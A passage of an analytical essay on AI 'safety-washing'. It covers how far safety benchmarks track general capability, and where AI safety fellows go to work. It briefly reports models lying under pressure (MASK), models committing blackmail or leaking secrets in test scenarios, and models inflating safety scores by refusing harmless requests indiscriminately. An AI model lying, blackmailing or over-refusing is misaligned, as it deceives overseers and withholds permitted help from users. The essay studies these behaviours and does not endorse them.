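where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here is an invented case with five models, in which the safety test swaps the second and third.

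| Model | Rank on ability | Rank on safety test | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Ren and colleagues would report this as a capabilities correlation of 90%. This means the two rankings nearly match, not that 90% of the safety score consists of ability. If the safety ranking were the exact reverse of the capability ranking, the correlation would be −100%.

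They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they noted that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. The ability tests in their table had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

### Which tests follow ability

The results for chat models include these:

| Test | What a model must do to score well | Correlation with ability |
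|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognise everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Pick true answers over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Give the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
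| CrowS-Pairs | Show no preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harming others in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

QuALITY and GPQA are ordinary exams, but they count as safety tests here because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight. TruthfulQA is the test of misconceptions that Joseph objected to in the Anthropic fellows' paper. The 81.2% figure supports his complaint that a model can do well on it by knowing the facts.

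But the figure for TruthfulQA depends on how the answers are scored. When models wrote their own answers and a judge marked only whether they were true, the correlation fell to 32.8%. A model could do well on that measure by replying "I have no comment" to every question. When the score also rewarded giving information, the correlation went back up to 72.9%.

ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality but gave opposite results. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records what it does when wrongdoing is rewarded. A more capable model knows more about most things, including ethics, but this need not improve its behaviour. Ren and colleagues thought the distinction between knowledge and behaviour might be useful, but warned against relying on it without measurement.

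Their results for weapons knowledge are the strangest. The test counts correct answers about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking against a model, and its scores had correlations with general ability of between −81% and −88%. It therefore tracks ability about as closely as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction. The test measures little except ability, at least in models that nobody has trained to withhold or forget such knowledge. Still, nobody could use it for safety-washing, because a larger model would get a worse score.

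Most of the bias tests that Ren and colleagues chose correlated only weakly with general ability. By this measure, work on reducing bias is often easier to distinguish from capabilities research than work on human preferences or scalable oversight is, whether or not fairness belongs to safety. This is awkward for anyone who suspects fairness researchers in particular of passing off other work as safety.

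There were exceptions. BBQ's ambiguous questions leave out the fact needed to answer, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information. A second set of BBQ questions supplies the fact and therefore tests reading comprehension. Its correlation with general ability was 76.8%. BBQ included this set only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result. Winogender, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, had a correlation of 75.6%.

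The low figures are also less certain than the high ones. For 26 independent models, the usual approximation gives a range of about −6% to 64% for a correlation of 33%, and about 64% to 92% for one of 82%. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 were different sizes of the same Qwen model. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs also changed sign, from −31.6% in base models to 28.5% in chat models. It seems safe to say that ETHICS scores follow ability much more closely than CrowS-Pairs scores do, but not that the bias tests are unrelated to ability.

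### One property, two scores

The clearest case in the study is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Researchers commonly score calibration in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether it measures anything beyond general ability.

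The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what actually happens, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues point out that one can split it into two parts. For a model that always gives the same confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, the split is

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the calibration error. The other term, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is right more than half the time. It does not measure whether the model's confidence is right.

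A model that gives each answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that gives each answer 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time would be overconfident, yet its Brier score would be much better (lower), at 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.098.

RMS calibration error drops the refinement term and takes the square root of what is left. It is 0 for the modest model and 0.09 for the boastful one, so it correctly ranks the modest model as better calibrated.

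Real models showed the same pattern. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. The contrast is less clear on other tests. On one test of common-sense reasoning, the correlation for RMS calibration error was 47.9%, above the paper's own limit for "low". Even so, a developer who wanted to report progress on calibration could choose the Brier score and almost certainly improve it by using a bigger model. This problem does not arise when a researcher uses the Brier score to compare two calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays much the same.

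### What follows from a high or low correlation

A safety method can be useful even if the test used to measure it correlates highly with general ability. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of ability comes with 5 more points on a truthfulness test. A laboratory releases a model that is 2 points more able than its last one, and its truthfulness score rises from 60 to 76. Ability explains 10 of the 16 points. The other 6 are differential safety progress, even if the test's correlation with ability is 80%.

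Researchers can isolate such gains by comparing a model before and after applying a method. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will keep making the comparison once a test becomes popular. They cite research on recognising corrupted images, where early papers used scores that adjusted for general ability but later ones gradually stopped using them. They would prefer tests that can't be misused, and they want designers of any new test to report its correlation with general ability.

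A high correlation may also reflect past success in safety training. A reader of Khoja's post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if ability did not improve safety. An author agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and depend on the choice of models. The reader also noted that someone could artificially lower a test's correlation by including more models with special safety training.

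Khoja himself wrote that the ideal would be training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to ability. If researchers found a way to make models more honest as they became more capable, and every developer used it, scores on honesty tests would correlate strongly with ability. The next researcher should then study something else, but it would be perverse to conclude that the earlier researchers had been doing capabilities work.

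A common reply to the whole argument is that good safety work may rightly improve ability too. A medical assistant that stops inventing drug doses is both safer and more useful. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that developers will make such improvements anyway, so people who care about safety should spend their limited time and money on problems that will remain in larger models.

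This argument is persuasive as advice on what to fund, provided developers fix the problem before it causes serious harm. It works less well as a definition of safety research. An improvement that prevents deaths two years earlier than the market would have reduces harm, even if safety scores still correlate with general ability.

Another reader thought correlation was the wrong thing to measure, because what matters for safety-washing is how much the score rises with ability. If every model scores between 90 and 91 on a test, in exact order of ability, the correlation is 100%, but nobody can advertise a gain of one point as a breakthrough. An author largely agreed, and said they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure.

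Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with general ability doesn't guarantee a good test either. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. A test with no correlation could also have the faults that Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety tests. Of those tests, 81% covered only risks that people had already identified, and only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues also point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

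A correlation between a safety test and general ability also does not show why anyone chose the test. A sincere researcher may use TruthfulQA simply because reviewers expect it. Ren and colleagues describe three ways safety-washing arises. Companies want good publicity, researchers frame capabilities work as safety to please grantmakers, and people assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be safety research. The last can happen without bad faith. The study does not count how often each happens.

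### The authors' own position

Nine of the paper's 12 authors were affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which has built many safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the paper and made the main decisions about its framing, had helped create ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, the weapons knowledge test and HarmBench. The paper used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

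Some of these did badly. ETHICS was among the tests most closely tied to ability, and so was ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that Hendrycks had also helped to create, at 97.9%. A group that wanted only to promote its own tests would probably not have published those figures. Still, the Center had its own tests in several of the areas that came out well, including jailbreaks and weapons knowledge. Scalable oversight, which came out badly, was popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the paper. The paper's code and full list of correlations are public, so readers who suspect bias can check the numbers themselves.

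The paper's correlations don't support its conclusion that alignment theory, the attempt to reason from general risks to particular research problems, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research. They do show that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict how a test will behave. But alignment theorists typically worry about systems much more capable than Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable chat model in the study. Khoja concedes in the post that a test with a high correlation may fail to capture the property people care about. If so, scores on MT-Bench could keep rising while the problem that worries the theorists gets worse.

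### Newer tests and newer models

Many of the same people soon tried to follow their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as by asking it to write publicity for a client with an embarrassing record. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believed. If the model's statement under pressure contradicted that belief, it had lied, even if the belief was wrong.

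Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The test clearly measures something other than knowledge. But its scoring may explain part of the negative figure, because a model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs on 50 questions out of 100 and a strong one on 90, and each lies on 40% of those. The weak model lies 20 times and scores 80, while the strong one lies 36 times and scores 64, although both lie at the same rate on questions where they have a consistent belief.

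A similar problem affects AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone. Their performance on ordinary tasks correlated strongly with how often they took any relevant action at a risky moment (0.906), but only weakly with how often they chose a safe action when they did act (0.239). An agent may therefore avoid sending money to a fraudster only because it can't find the payment button. Eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely, but two of them show that agents with similar general ability can differ widely in safety. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on ordinary tasks and chose safely 88.0% of the time, while another agent scored 52.8% and chose safely only 31.4% of the time.

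In robot planning, incompetence can lower a model's safety score. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) measured how often models wrote robot plans that were both workable and safe. This safety rate was roughly the share of plans that were workable multiplied by "safety intention", a measure of how far the model took danger into account. If the workable share doubles from 40% to 80% and safety intention stays at 50%, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40%. Among 18 open models, larger ones wrote far more workable plans, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57% and improved only about a sixth as fast. A developer could therefore truthfully report a large gain in safe plans when almost all of it came from better planning.

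Some safety tests whose scores don't track general ability may mostly measure how readily a model refuses. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns in the results of up to 192 models on eight safety tests. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless questions that look dangerous. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing indiscriminately. The low correlations Ren and colleagues found between ability and jailbreak resistance show that ability alone doesn't make a model resistant, but they can't show that the resistant models were distinguishing harmful requests from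 harmless ones.

The closest follow-up to the 2024 study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models. As with calibration, the link to general ability depended on which metric was used. On R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of agents at work and label the unsafe ones, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records a model labels correctly, had a correlation of 0.16. R-Judge's official score was worse than either for some purposes, because a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

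Their work also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 with nine models but 0.16 with 20. Two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared with 18. More capable models also seemed more likely to commit blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. That correlation shrank from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, though it's unclear from the data whether the link really weakened. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so some of their moderate correlations would probably change with more models too.

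The same test can be treated as a measure of ability in one paper and of safety in another. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their tendency to behave safely. It measured ability using the LMArena leaderboard, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as a test of alignment.

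Evidence from recent models suggests that greater ability still doesn't improve every kind of safety. *HearsayBench* (2026) tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models, yet it was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models from different companies could have similar ability but quite different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices affect safety.

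These newer results can't show whether around half of safety tests still follow general ability, because several of the designers set out to measure something separate from it. Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2024 comparison on 2026 models. TruthfulQA's history is a good reason to repeat it. At first, larger models did worse on that test because they had picked up more of the misconceptions in their training data. Even larger models later reversed the trend, and Khoja thought it reasonable to predict the same reversal for sycophancy.

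## Whether safety posts serve as a step to capabilities jobs

Employment records can partly test the charge that people use safety posts to get into capabilities research. Every available count suggests that most people who complete a safety fellowship stay in safety. Estimates of the share who go into capabilities range from about 1% to about 10%, depending on who was counted and how.

### Where former fellows work

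The most detailed figures come from MATS, which in early and mid-2024 surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, held between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (preventing harm even from a system with bad goals), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78% in safety. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

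MATS originally put that last figure at 7%, or five people. It then removed two who had not finished the programme in the period covered and two who had first answered in September 2024. Including the two late replies would give three people out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

One of the three said they were on Anthropic's pretraining team, another described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third said they were at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to make AI safer. Only the first was clearly in a capabilities job.

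The low response rate is a bigger problem than the correction. About 85 alumni didn't reply, and people who had left the field had less reason to answer a survey about careers in it. If 15% of the nonrespondents had gone into capabilities, the share among all alumni would have been about 9%.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. About 80% seemed to be working in safety. When a reader asked about the companies that build the most advanced models, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked there outside the safety teams. Clay sorted the profiles quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, with no formal definition of safety work. The sample also left out anyone who hadn't mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

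The 4.5% only approximates the share who are capabilities researchers. It would include a policy adviser at OpenAI but not an engineer training models at a small start-up. Job titles can also mislead. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was about to join a safety team at Anthropic with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't identify the team. Several of the nine fellowships prepare people for policy work, so the share among technical researchers could be higher. At the extreme, if all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its fellows in the sample.

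More recent figures from MATS cover more people in less detail. MATS advertised that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working on safety or security. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, Ryan Kidd gave the same percentage for 446 fellows, some of them independent researchers living on grants. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* now reports 631 participants, with 75% of alumni in the field.

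The drop from 80% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving, because the advertised figure excluded recent graduates, who may still be looking for work. When MATS followed up 18 fellows from a 2024 extension programme, 17% had not found a job within five months. The people in the remaining 25% don't all go into capabilities either, since that group can include people who are studying, unemployed or working in an unrelated field.

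*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) is a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. A commenter on the post, evidently from MATS because the comment refers to "our alumni", put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. If 75% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies that just over 9% work in capabilities, or nearly 60 people if the rate holds for all 631 participants.

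That is several times the 1.4% in the 2024 survey. Alumni have had more time to change jobs since then, and tracking careers also covers people who don't answer surveys. The commenter cited "longitudinal" career data but didn't include the data or say what counted as a capabilities role, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is real.

A fellowship can help someone get a job in either safety or capabilities. In late 2025 MATS asked 123 alumni who volunteered for a survey how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named better skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS is "just a stepping stone", meaning that fellows who don't produce something good there may struggle to get hired afterwards.

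Most of the 18 fellows in the follow-up had hoped to join a leading AI company, though MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned this and succeeded. Those companies also have safety teams, so hoping to join one isn't evidence of wanting to work on capabilities.

### When a fellowship would do more harm than good

Suppose a programme sends *s* people into safety and *c* into capabilities. If each safety hire does an amount of good *b*, and each capabilities hire does an amount of harm *h*, the programme does more good than harm when

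*sb* > *ch*, or *h*/*b* < *s*/*c*.

With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the programme does as much harm as good only if a capabilities hire does eight times as much harm as a safety hire does good. That multiple would be about 18 using Clay's estimates and 56 using the 2024 survey.

Defenders of fellowships think the harm is much smaller than the good because so few people work on safety. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of them imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, which the commenter thought a very pessimistic split, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1.

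The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers might matter more than the number of each. In a simple model, suppose a dangerous system will arrive once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, *K*. With *C* researchers, this takes *K*/*C* years. In that time, *S* safety researchers do *SK*/*C* years of work, so the amount of safety work done before the system arrives depends on *S*/*C*. In the invented example, the system arrives about 5% sooner, but safety researchers do 43% more work before then.

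In this model, a programme helps as long as it produces fewer than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. The commenter from MATS thought the true break-even point was probably closer to 100, though ten "isn't crazy". In 2023 MATS had estimated that one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that safety had more easy discoveries left to make and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation".

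The model treats every researcher as equally productive and assumes that safety research is the only useful preparation. Governments need time to prepare as well, and in the example they would lose 5% of theirs. The remark about image generation also doesn't apply to someone on Anthropic's pretraining team, who helps to build some of the most capable models in the world. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each fellow who goes into capabilities does as much harm as 50 typical capabilities researchers. With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the results would be:

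| Typical capabilities researchers whose harm cancels the good of one safety researcher | Good divided by harm if those who leave are typical | Good divided by harm if each counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 16 |
| 10 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.8 |

The programme does more harm than good only in the last case, but in the one above it the good only slightly outweighs the harm. So the defenders' argument depends mainly on how much harm a strong researcher does at a leading company, which nobody has measured, and much less on whether the ratio of jobs is eight to one or 18 to one.

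The effect of a MATS graduate taking a capabilities job depends partly on who would otherwise have taken it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that the leading AI companies had been growing two- to threefold a year. A company growing that fast will usually hire someone else if a MATS graduate turns it down, so the graduate speeds it up only by being better than the next candidate. The same reasoning applies to safety jobs, but Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety employers have money and openings and still find it extremely hard to hire people who are good enough. If so, safety hires are harder to replace, which strengthens the case for the fellowships.

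### What the ratio leaves out

Counting where fellows end up doesn't show how the fellowship changed their careers. MATS argued in 2023 that its typical participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics who would probably have worked in AI anyway. On that view, the programme deserves little blame for those who go into capabilities work, and it may have drawn others away from it.

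But Kidd has also argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. Those people were already heading for safety research, so the programme may have made them better at it but didn't add them to the field.

A programme's estimated effect depends on what its graduates would have done without it. Suppose 80 graduates go into safety and 10 into capabilities. If 70 would have gone into safety and 5 into capabilities without the programme, it has added 10 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, a ratio of only two to one. But if 40 would have gone into safety and 50 into capabilities, it has moved 40 people from capabilities to safety.

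Coefficient Giving has some evidence that programmes change careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named a programme or organisation it had funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. But the survey covered people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed most people who joined a programme and later moved to capabilities work. The respondents also knew that a funder was running the survey, which may have affected their answers.

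A harder objection is that some safety research speeds up capabilities. One commenter on the post argued that methods which make current systems behave well, but won't work on much more powerful ones, may mostly help companies advance faster. People who develop such methods would then be in the same category as the capabilities hires. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument.

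Kidd accepts part of the premise, telling The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work" and giving reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. If two of every eight safety hires were really harmful, the ratio of good to harmful hires would fall from eight to one to two to one. If four were, there would be five harmful hires for every four good ones. Better employment data can't show how many are harmful, because that depends on what the safety staff produce.

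In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Habryka judges a programme by whether the places it sends people reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or for helping others understand the situation accurately. This test doesn't separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs, so a safety job at a leading AI company could be a bad outcome even if the employee never works on capabilities.

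The few people with the most influence can also differ from the average. Another commenter argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was, loosely speaking, a result of efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter wrote that, if so, those efforts had probably done far more harm than good so far. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious, and argued that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with a long public record of altruistic concern, which makes it one of the few places people turn to for ideas about AI.

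The grantmaker who wrote the post agreed with much of Habryka's reply and doubted that slower progress would have gained much useful time. The grantmaker thought that without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks more blindly. These judgements can't be tested, but they show the weakness of giving every graduate equal weight, since a single founder could outweigh hundreds of ordinary hires, for good or ill. The chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in the same post that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

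### People who moved, and why

The best-known recent move of this kind came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that Besiroglu helped found and that studies trends in AI. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI systems, and its stated goal is to automate all work. Besiroglu said this would create great abundance and much higher living standards. So the founders didn't present the move as a compromise of their principles, though they also stood to make money from it.

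It is debatable whether they had left "safety". Epoch's research on computing power and the pace of AI progress is useful both to people who worry about AI and to people who want to build it. Someone who studies how fast AI is advancing may decide that it should advance faster, without having pretended to believe otherwise.

The careerist explanation fits Dario Amodei even less well. He had spoken publicly about the risks years before he co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, recalled that even people very worried about safety had accepted one argument for starting such a company, that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. Kidd replied that slightly older models are now good enough for much research into how models work, though some other kinds of safety research need newer ones. Kidd thought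 the companies stay at the frontier mainly to make money. That may be true of the companies today, but it doesn't explain why Amodei took up AI safety.

Some people move because advisers concerned about AI risk tell them it could help. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, lists some non-safety jobs at leading AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* holds that even safety research at those companies does more harm than good. 80,000 Hours replied that non-safety jobs there can be the best career step for some of its readers. A fellow who followed this advice might be seriously mistaken about how to reduce risk, but would still be trying to reduce it.

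Motives can also be mixed from the start. The alumnus about to join the safety team at Anthropic told MATS that the job would contribute directly to useful alignment work and also build "career capital, savings, etc." In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. That is some evidence against greed as a motive, but an ambitious person might also work unpaid for three months to get a better job.

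Staying in a safety job doesn't prove that a researcher is sincere. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that safety staff at the leading companies earn the same rates as their colleagues, so a careerist who wants money has little reason to switch teams. The big pay rise comes from leaving a non-profit for a company. By Kidd's rough and possibly outdated estimates, a research scientist at FAR AI earned $100,000 to $170,000, while a junior software engineer at a leading company could expect around $350,000.

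Suppose 20 of 100 fellows came mainly to advance their careers and 80 came because they were worried about AI. If 20% of the careerists and 5% of the others later move into capabilities, four people from each group will move. Learning that a fellow has moved should therefore raise the chance that they were a careerist from 20% to only 50%. The other 16 careerists will never take a capabilities job, and an alumni survey will probably count most of them among the programme's successes.

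## Whether the reasons people enter predict useful research

If people who join AI safety to advance their careers do work as useful as everyone else's, a fellowship loses little by admitting them. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether they do. A test would need truthful information about why people entered and a good measure of what their research achieved, and both are hard to get. The closest evidence comes from admissions to MATS. Economists have also studied how scientists' motives relate to their output, and whether better pay or career prospects discourage committed people from taking public service jobs.

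### Who gets chosen at MATS

*MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026) collects 31 analyses of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni publications. It is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, although whoever wrote it apparently had access to MATS's records. MATS's *Summer 2026* page confirms the size of the latest round covered, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and another MATS page describes a staged application process much like the one in the analysis. Neither page gives the results of the analyses, so those results are provisional until MATS confirms them.

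About 2,200 people applied for that round. The application asked them to rank AI risks and scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, one of the 31 analyses, treats this score as a sign of whether applicants work on AI safety "for the right reasons". At the end of the process, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and applicants with higher scores were more likely to be ranked.

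| Applicants, by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share whom a mentor ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The risk-ranking score had an AUC of 0.646, with a margin of error from 0.607 to 0.688.

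That is clearly better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting people. Going by the table, mentors ranked about 188 applicants, about 40 of them from the two lowest fifths. A programme that rejected everyone in those two groups would lose about a fifth of the people its mentors wanted.

The score is also a doubtful measure of motive, because it reflects agreement with MATS about which risks matter most. Someone very worried about AI-assisted fraud might score low, while an ambitious applicant who has read the right introductory course might score high. MATS tells applicants they should already be familiar with "AI risk models".

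The risk-ranking score may also partly reflect skill. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* looked at 791 applicants for experimental research who had reached the final stage. A combined rating of their research, technical and personal skills predicted which applicants mentors ranked, with an AUC of 0.678. Adding the risk-ranking score raised the AUC to 0.705, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

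A count of applicants' past safety activities, such as courses and research programmes, had almost no predictive value (AUC 0.525). The count doesn't reflect how serious each activity was, so three superficial programmes score higher than one serious one. How long applicants had been involved in AI safety was a little more predictive (AUC 0.597) among the 1,235 who gave a usable answer.

### Being chosen and doing well

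All of these figures concern who gets chosen, and a quality that helps people get chosen may not help them do good research. *MATS fellow selection* reports, for example, that MATS's coding test predicted admission well in three rounds, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

This doesn't prove that coding ability is useless, because MATS mostly admits good coders, and small differences among them may not matter much. Selection also makes it hard to judge whether motives matter. If MATS turns away most people who seem uncommitted, we can't tell from its records how they would have performed.

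When *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* appeared, the summer 2026 round had only just begun and its fellows' work had not been rated, so the analysis used three earlier rounds. It estimated how much of the variation in mentors' ratings could be predicted from fellows' applications, on a scale from 0%, where the applications are no help, to 100%, where they predict every rating exactly.

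| Round | Fellows | Rated safety motivation included? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | No | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | Yes | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | Yes | 26% |

The written summary puts the figure below 25% in every round, but by the analysis's own numbers it was 25% or higher in two of the three. Those numbers are probably too high, because in a small sample even features unrelated to the ratings will appear to explain some of the variation by chance. Chance alone would produce roughly 5% to 9% in round 7, so the 8% is no evidence that those applications predicted anything. The later rounds used more features, so chance would produce about 11% to 17%, and their figures were higher than that.

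Safety motivation may not explain the jump after round 7, because reviewers began scoring research independence, publication record and technical execution at the same time, and the percentages cover all the features together. In the analysis, research independence looked meaningful in both later rounds, but no feature was consistently strong in all three.

The ratings also partly measure motivation itself. Mentors scored each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment (commitment to reducing AI risk), and the analysis averaged the four scores. A fellow who got 8 out of 10 for everything would average 8, while one who got 8 for skill and execution but 5 for knowledge and mission alignment would average 6.5, even though the mentor thought they were equally good at research. If the first fellow also looked more motivated on paper, motivation would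 seem to predict performance partly because the performance score included it.

Dropping mission alignment from the average wouldn't fully solve this. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, depending on the round. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would have been about 25%. Mentors may therefore give higher marks for research execution to fellows whose commitment they admire, or assume that fellows who run experiments well must care about the mission.

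Publications depend less on a mentor's impression. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used applications to predict whether fellows later published, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But it tested the predictions on the same fellows used to make them, which inflates the AUCs, and one round had only 21 fellows. In rounds 8 and 9, the most useful feature was whether people had published before.

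The ratings bear on the argument between Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka over whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse. Kidd said that mentors' ratings had consistently risen, but *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives nearly flat averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10 for rounds 6 to 9. These averages are evidence against both a collapse in quality and a steady improvement. Habryka's doubts about the newer mentors' priorities would apply to these ratings too.

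### Scientists' motives and their patents

Research on other scientists has larger samples and a measure of output that doesn't come from a supervisor. In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), Sauermann and Cohen studied 1,707 people with PhDs who did research and development for companies. In 2001 the participants rated how much they cared about seven features of a job, including salary, intellectual challenge and contributing to society. In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years. Sauermann and Cohen controlled for differences in field, experience, training and type of employer.

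People who cared one standard deviation more about intellectual challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications, and those who cared one standard deviation more about salary had 15.9% more. Caring about contributing to society made no detectable difference, and the estimate is precise enough that an effect much above 10% in either direction is unlikely. Caring about career advancement also made no detectable difference, while people who wanted more responsibility had fewer patents.

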